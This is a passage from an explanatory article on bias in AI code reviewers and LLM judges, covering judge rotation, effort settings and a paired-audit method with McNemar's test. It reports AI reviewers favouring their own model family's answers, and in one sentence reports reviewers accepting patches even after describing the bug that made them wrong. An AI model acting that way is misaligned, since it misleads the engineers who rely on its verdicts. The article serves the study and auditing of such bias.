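The vote can also increase the bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the judge chooses between them independently on each of five criteria. If it has a 60% chance of preferring its own answer on clarity and a 50% chance on each of the other four, its own answer wins the vote 54% of the time. If the chance is 60% on every criterion, its own answer wins 68% of the time, compared with 60% when the judge is asked a single question. The method therefore depends on criteria specific enough that a general liking for an answer doesn't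 affect them all.

Only 3% of the questions involved writing code. For code, Faros AI's checklist reviewer provides better evidence on written criteria. Persuasive comments didn't change its scores, but there was no version without a checklist to compare it with. A checklist can also turn a bias into a formal criterion. An item such as "clear and well documented" would give a reviewer a reason to mark down Mara, the hypothetical engineer who writes few comments, even if her team has never asked for more.

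### Rotating several models

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose a way to even out differences in strictness between models without extra reviews. They designed it for benchmarks, where several models answer the same questions and judges score the answers:

1. Choose a panel of judges, for example five, and put them in a fixed order.
2. Shuffle the questions, so that a run of similar questions doesn't always go to the same judge.
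3. Give the first answer to the first judge, the second to the second, and so on, returning to the first judge after the fifth.
4. If each question needs several scores, have the model answer it afresh for each one, and continue the rotation from one question to the next without restarting it.
5. Average all the scores.

The method works because each judge's strictness is measured relative to the panel's average. If one judge scores half a point above that average, the other judges' differences from it must total half a point below, so all the differences add up to zero. When every judge is used equally often, these differences cancel out.

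Zhu and colleagues compare rotation with two alternatives. In the formulas below, *N* is the total number of scores, *G* the variance between one model's answers to the same question, *J* the variance in strictness between judges, and *E* the remaining noise. Apart from the differences between questions, which affect every method equally, the variance of the average score is

*(G + J + E) / N* if a random judge scores each answer,

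*(5G + E) / N* if all five judges score every answer, and

*(G + E) / N* with rotation.

Rotating the judges removes *J* without increasing *G*. Random assignment leaves *J* in place because, by chance, it uses some judges more than others. Having all five judges score every answer also removes *J*, but the same budget then covers only a fifth as many answers, which multiplies *G* by five.

The researchers tested this on five models, which also served as the judges. On a benchmark of 80 general questions, with five scores per question, they checked how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. This happened in 51% of runs with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all five judges scoring every answer, and 20% with rotation. On a benchmark of mental-health conversations, all three methods that used several judges picked the panel's top model every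 time.

An engineering team could rotate its reviewers in the same way. In the earlier example, two equally good engineers had approval rates of 51% and 70% because one team's reviewer was stricter. If each engineer's changes alternated between the two reviewers, both engineers would have a rate of about 60%. The rotation should run separately for each author, because in a single queue with two reviewers, an engineer who happened to open every second pull request would always get the same reviewer.

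Rotating reviewers makes authors' averages comparable, but it doesn't make any single verdict fairer, because a change assigned to the strict reviewer is still judged strictly.

### A bias that every model shares

Averaging can't remove a bias that all the reviewers have in common. With *K* reviewers used equally often,

*average score = quality + shared bias + (sum of the reviewers' separate leanings) / K.*

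Adding reviewers shrinks only the last term. Suppose a lenient, a middling and a strict reviewer give a well-commented function 8, 7 and 6. If each takes off half a point when the comments are sparse, they give the sparsely commented version 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5. The average falls from 7 to 6.5, so the full half-point penalty remains. If only one of the three applied the penalty, the averages would differ by about 0.17 points.

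Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They treat the panel's average as the standard to recover, so a bias shared by all its members becomes part of the standard. In the prestige experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the nine models favoured highly ranked institutions by an average of about 0.07 points on rejected papers. A panel of those nine would have been less biased than the worst of them, but would still have favoured those institutions.

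Reviewers share self-preference only in part, because each favors its own model family. If each of five reviewers from different families adds half a point to work by its own family, rotating among them reduces the average bonus to 0.1 points for each family. Engineers who use any of the five models would then be on equal terms with each other, but someone who writes without a model would get no bonus.

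### Checking whether the code works

The remaining remedy is to give the reviewer better evidence. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used Python web framework. All 90 passed the original tests, but by a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses this kind of review.

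The reviewers could read the whole project, run commands, and write and run their own tests. In the contest-code experiment, a model had to reason through test cases without running them, and "correct code" comments still swayed it. Shen, Zhang and Wang varied only the model and its effort setting, which controls how much work it does before answering. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort.

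| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, although the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews. But every reviewer had the same tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from running code rather than from more thinking.

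The acceptance rates may also overstate how often the reviewers were wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that checked the labels judged that the original bug report didn't specify the behaviour the stronger test required. Without those patches, high effort still did better than low, but the difference was no longer clear for any model.

### Whether a more accurate reviewer is a fairer one

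The patches in this experiment were anonymous, so the results aren't evidence of less author bias. A model could treat authors equally or very unequally with the same overall accuracy. For example, Opus at high effort accepted 45% of wrong patches. If it saw names, it might accept 45% from everybody, or 35% from one group and 55% from another. Shen and colleagues plan to vary a note from the patch's author in a later study.

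There are still good reasons to expect a more accurate reviewer to be less biased. Irrelevant notes had the most effect on models that were unsure which program was right, and a failed test reduces that uncertainty. Very high accuracy also limits how large the bias can be. If a reviewer accepts at least 98% of working code whoever the stated author is, the approval rates for two authors' working code can't differ by more than 2 percentage points. But a team would have to measure that accuracy with the author cues present, since a reviewer that does well on anonymous code might do worse when the author is named.

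On this reasoning, Opus has more room to be lenient towards some authors' faulty code than to be harsh on their good code, because it rejected only 6% of the correct patches but accepted almost half of the wrong ones.

Reviewers also sometimes accept a patch despite finding the bug in it. Across all three models, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect that made it wrong. An author's reputation could therefore influence whether a reviewer accepts a patch, even if the reviewer finds every bug.

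The study's prompt included a rule that may be an easy way to protect against indirect bias. Reviewers were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to treat remarks about style as feedback. A model that followed this rule could still complain about Mara's sparse comments, but it couldn't reject her code for them. The study didn't compare this prompt with one that lacked the rule, so how well the rule works is unknown.

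### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the author | Direct bias | Google's engineers still guessed the author in 77% of ordinary reviews; the trial didn't measure bias | Less context, and perhaps slower human reviews |
| Disguise the writing | Self-preference | Two synonyms reduced it, but paraphrasing the rival answer increased it | An extra model call, and a review of altered work |
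| Swap the order | Position bias | Cancels a constant advantage for one position, but leaves self-preference | Twice as many calls |
| Choose by written criteria | Self-preference | Fell by 31.5% on average in four models, mostly because of one | Longer, more expensive reviews |
| Rotate several models | Differences in severity | A different top model from the full panel's in 20% of runs, compared with 51% for one judge | No extra reviews, but several models to run |
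| Check the code with more effort | Possibly direct bias, through fewer errors | Opus accepted 45% of wrong patches instead of 67%; author bias untested | 12 cents a review for Opus instead of 4 |

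## How a team can test its own reviewer

The effects of author and surface cues differ between models, prompts and kinds of work, so a team has to test its own reviewer. It can do this with a paired audit of its old pull requests. The most useful recent guide is *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that make decisions about patients. *Instability Floors* describes how to separate an agent's response to how a patient is described from the agent's ordinary inconsistency, and most of the procedure also works for code.

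### Setting up a paired audit

1. Collect past pull requests whose quality the team now knows. Good ones passed their tests and caused no bugs in the following months, while bad ones failed a test or later needed a fix. The sample needs both, because a name could make the reviewer too strict with working code or too lenient with broken code.
2. Restore the project to its state on the day of each pull request, so that the reviewer can't see later fixes. Remove the real author from the description, file headers, commit history and linked discussions.
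3. Choose one author cue, such as a name or a job title, and put it in the same place in every prompt. Change nothing else.
4. Prepare four versions of each pull request: one for each of the two names, one with a meaningless invented name, and one with no name.
5. Review all the versions in random order, each in a fresh session, with the same model, prompt, settings and tools as in production.
6. Review one version of every pull request a second time, unchanged, to measure noise.

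The team can use the invented name to check whether adding any name affects the verdict, as it did for Qwen in the LessWrong experiment. Bellibatlu and colleagues included similar controls, such as the patient's eye colour and an invented nationality.

A team can easily change more than the cue by accident. In the medical pilot, the model declined one prompt, and the researchers sent it again with extra wording. That prompt belonged to the baseline group, which every other group was compared with, so two results that had looked like bias were useless. A team should check automatically that only the cue differs between its prompts.

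The audit also needs a check that it can detect a bias. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on hiring, lending and medical decisions, planted a large bias and confirmed that its method detected it. A team could do the same by telling the reviewer to be stricter with one of the names in a small batch. If the results don't change, the name may not be reaching the model.

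### Measuring the noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran one agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients, with nothing changed between runs. Two runs on the same patient gave different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A team should therefore measure this rate for its own reviewer, separately for each kind of verdict, such as approval or a risk label. If one kind of verdict varies much more than the rest, its instructions may be vague.

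Setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero doesn't always remove the noise. It did for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still sometimes gave different verdicts on the same input. A zero-temperature audit can also mislead if the production reviewer runs at a higher temperature. If a name lowers a change's chance of approval from 51% to 49%, it hardly matters in production, but at zero temperature it would flip the verdict every time.

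Audits often report how many verdicts change when the name changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this is a poor measure of a small bias, because for a yes-or-no verdict

*expected share of changed verdicts = noise + (shift in the chance of approval)²,*

where the noise is the average for the two names. A name that lowers the chance of approval by 10 percentage points adds only 0.1², or 1 point, to the share of changed verdicts. A share no higher than the noise is therefore not evidence of fairness. The direction of the changes is much more informative.

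### Comparing two names

Suppose a team's reviewer judges each of 400 changes twice, once with Theo named as the author and once with Mara. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Approved as Mara's | Rejected as Mara's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved as Theo's | 250 | 34 |
| Rejected as Theo's | 16 | 100 |

The reviewer approves 284 changes (71%) under Theo's name and 266 (66.5%) under Mara's, a gap of 4.5 points. To check whether this could be chance, the team can use *McNemar's test*, which considers only the 50 changes whose verdicts differ. The other 350 got the same verdict under both names, so they contribute nothing to the gap. If the name had no effect, each of the 50 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the split should be close to 25 and 25. The test statistic is

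*(34 − 16)² / (34 + 16) = 324 / 50 = 6.48,*

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. A split this uneven would arise by chance about once in a hundred audits.

Now suppose that 49 verdicts also change when the team reviews Theo's version a second time, 25 in one direction and 24 in the other. Counting changed verdicts would suggest that the name has no effect, since 50 is hardly more than 49. The team would see the bias only by comparing how many verdicts changed in each direction.

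Pairing also makes the test much more sensitive. If the team treated 71% and 66.5% as results from two unrelated sets of 400 changes, the p-value would be about 0.17, and the team would probably conclude there was no bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses McNemar's test in the same way, on résumés that are identical except for demographic details.

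Statistical software offers several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, 2013) found that the "exact" version is too cautious and misses real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, or the simple formula above if the team can accept slightly too many false alarms. The choice hardly matters here, because the p-value is 0.011 with the simple and mid-p versions and 0.015 with the exact one.

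McNemar's test detects only bias in one consistent direction. If a name helps some changes and hurts others, as Popov's filenames did, the effects can cancel out. To find these effects, the team would have to run the reviewer several times on each change under each name.

### How many changes to test

The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives a formula for the number of changes an audit needs. With *d* for the share of changes whose verdicts differ and *g* for the gap in approval rates,

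*number of changes = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g².*

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In the example, *d* is 0.125 and *g* is 0.045, so the team needs about 480 changes. With 400, it would miss a bias of this size more than a quarter of the time.

| Share of verdicts that differ | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 4.5 points | Gap of 6 points |
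| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 1,570 | 310 | 170 |
| 12.5% | 2,450 | 480 | 270 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 770 | 430 |

Small gaps take a lot of data to detect, and even more when the reviewer is noisy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that a comparison on 400 items needs roughly 40 to 50 differing results, though the number depends on how unevenly they split. With 50 differing results, any split more even than 32 to 18 is not significant.

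A team could detect bias more easily by testing borderline changes, since an author's name is unlikely to alter the verdict on a corrected typo. But the gap in verdicts between authors would be larger on these changes than in ordinary work, so the team would still need a random sample to estimate the overall gap.

An audit of 480 changes takes 2,400 reviews, because each change is reviewed in four versions, plus one repeat. At 12 cents a review, the cost Shen and colleagues reported for Opus 5.5 at high effort, the audit would cost about $290. Finding enough old changes of known quality may be harder than paying for the reviews. A small team whose reviewer gives scores can compare scores instead of verdicts, because a score may shift even when the verdict doesn't.

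### Testing for indirect bias

An audit that changes only the author's name can't detect a penalty for a harmless style. Bellibatlu and colleagues make a similar point about medical records, where a model might ignore a stated label but still respond to how a record is written. To test for indirect bias, the team has to change the style and keep the author cue fixed.

A team can pick one habit, such as writing few comments, and make a second version of each code change that differs only in that habit. Both versions should pass the same tests, and someone should check a sample by hand, because tests rarely cover everything. If a language model does the rewriting, it may alter other things too, so a useful control is to have the same model rewrite the code without changing the habit.

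The reviewer then judges both versions, and McNemar's test applies as before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 300 changes the reviewer approves 27 only with the extra comments and 12 only without them. The test statistic is (27 − 12)² / 39 = 5.77, with a p-value of about 0.02. The approval rate is 15 / 300, or 5 percentage points, lower without the extra comments.

To find out whom this affects, the team counts how often different authors use the style in their real work. If 60% of newcomers' changes have sparse comments, compared with 20% of everyone else's, the expected gap is

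*5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 2 percentage points,*

or four more rejections in 200 changes. If newcomers' actual approval rate is 9 points lower, this habit explains about 2 of those points. The rest could come from other habits or from real differences in quality.

This calculation assumes the penalty is the same whoever wrote the code. Adding comments to Mara's code may not have the same effect as removing them from Theo's, so the test should include plenty of code by people who normally write few comments.

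### Mistakes that distort the result

Counting repeated reviews as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose the team reviews its 400 changes five times under each name, and the reviewer gives the same verdict every time. The counts of 34 and 16 become 170 and 80, the statistic rises from 6.48 to 32.4, and the p-value falls below one in ten million, although the extra runs added no information. Janzen and colleagues made a similar mistake by treating eleven reviews of each submission as separate evidence about gender.

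The team should instead average the runs for each change and then compare the 400 averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, has a built-in correction for repeated samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for different wordings of the same question by resampling whole questions. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

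Trying many names and reporting the largest gap is just as misleading. Four names make six pairs. If Theo and Mara were only the pair with the largest gap, the usual Holm correction would multiply their p-value by six, from 0.011 to about 0.065. The correction has to cover every comparison the team ran, including those it doesn't report. Choosing one main comparison in advance is simpler.

Morla and colleagues found a less obvious form of this mistake in an earlier draft of their own paper. The gap between the highest and lowest averages among six demographic groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, and they took this for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers are. If the noise follows a bell curve, the ratio is about 2.25 even without bias. To correct for this, they shuffle the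 group labels within each set of otherwise identical cases thousands of times and check how often the groups' averages are at least as far apart as in the real data.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, points out that a name can also suggest social class, region and when a family immigrated, as well as ethnicity. The study asked each model what gender and ethnicity it inferred from every name. This is a good check, but it should also cover age, class and nationality, since the names Theo and Mara may suggest differences in more than gender. A job title tests the effect of seniority more directly than any name.

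Even a perfect audit of "Theo" and "Mara" is evidence about only those two names. To draw a conclusion about men and women, the team needs many names for each and has to count each name, rather than each review, as one observation. Counting by name can make a large difference. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini showed language models the same startup pitch under different founders' names and universities, and asked how much they would invest. A change over time in how GPT-4.1 treated founders with French names had a corrected p-value below 0.001 when each response counted as one observation, but 0.13 when each name did.

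The same study shows why a team can't assume that a result will hold for a new model, or for the same model later. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with white American names. A year later, under the same model identifier, the difference was gone. The nine effects taken together had changed significantly, although no single change remained significant in the stricter analysis by name. The 2025 run didn't record which model had answered, so Facchini can't say why the results changed.

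Some biases lasted longer. Every model in every run favoured founders from elite universities, but the size of the preference varied. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. In October 2026, Google also began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model. A team should therefore record the model version with every review, keep its audit materials, and repeat the audit whenever the model or prompt changes.

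### What review logs can add

A paired audit covers only the cues that the team thought to test. The logs of real reviews can show where else to look. A simple comparison of approval rates mixes bias with differences in the work, but a regression can compare changes that are alike in the ways the log records. For example,

*log-odds of approval = a + b × newcomer + c × size + file + task + e × later defect,*

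where *newcomer* is 1 for a newcomer's change and 0 for anyone else's, and *file* and *task* adjust for the part of the project and the kind of work. If *b* is negative, the reviewer approves newcomers' changes less often than similar changes by others. The outcome should be the verdict on the first submission, because most changes pass eventually.

Here too, the margin of error has to account for related reviews. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested whether models judge court cases fairly, did this by grouping results by court document. For a review log, it makes most sense to group by author. If eight newcomers opened 900 pull requests, the team has evidence about only eight people, which is rarely enough for a firm conclusion.

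Later defects are the best measure of quality in most logs, but they can't measure changes that never merged, because those changes can't cause bugs in production. If an author revised a rejected change and it then merged, its later bugs are evidence about the revised version, not the rejected one. If newcomers' merged changes break less often than other people's, the reviewer may be holding newcomers to a higher standard, or newcomers may be getting easier tasks.

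Regression is useful for deciding what to audit. If the newcomers' gap grows from 3 points to 8 in the week the team switches to a new model, and the work hasn't changed much, the team has a good reason to run a paired audit of the new model. Regression can't settle whether the author's identity caused a gap, because it can't adjust for what nobody recorded, such as how clear the code was.

### Deciding whether a gap matters

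A statistically significant gap can be too small to worry about, and a small audit can miss a serious one. So the team should decide before the audit how large a gap it would accept, for example 2 percentage points, and then compare the whole range of uncertainty around the measured gap with that limit.

In the example with Theo and Mara, the 95% range for the gap is 1.1 to 7.9 points. The reviewer almost certainly favours Theo's name, but the gap could still be below the 2-point limit. If every review round has the same chance of approval, the measured gap of 4.5 points means about 19 extra rounds for Mara over 200 changes, with a 95% range of about 4 to 35.

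A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the reviewer is fair. If an audit of 100 changes finds 10 approved only under Theo's name and 8 only under Mara's, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in approval rates runs from 10 points in Theo's favour to 6 in Mara's. To conclude that any bias is acceptably small, the team needs an *equivalence test*, which by convention requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the acceptable limit. If there is no bias and 12.5% of verdicts differ through noise, the team would need about 2,700 changes for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 2 points.

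The team should also look at the results for working and broken code separately. If the gap is in working code, Mara waits longer for approvals she deserves. If it is in broken code, more of Theo's bugs get through, which hurts the whole team.

How much evidence a team needs before acting depends on how it uses the reviewer's verdicts. If the reviewer only leaves comments, a team that finds a 4.5-point gap might reasonably collect more data first. If the reviewer blocks merges, or its verdicts count in appraisals, it makes more sense to remove the author's name from the prompt immediately, since that takes almost no work.
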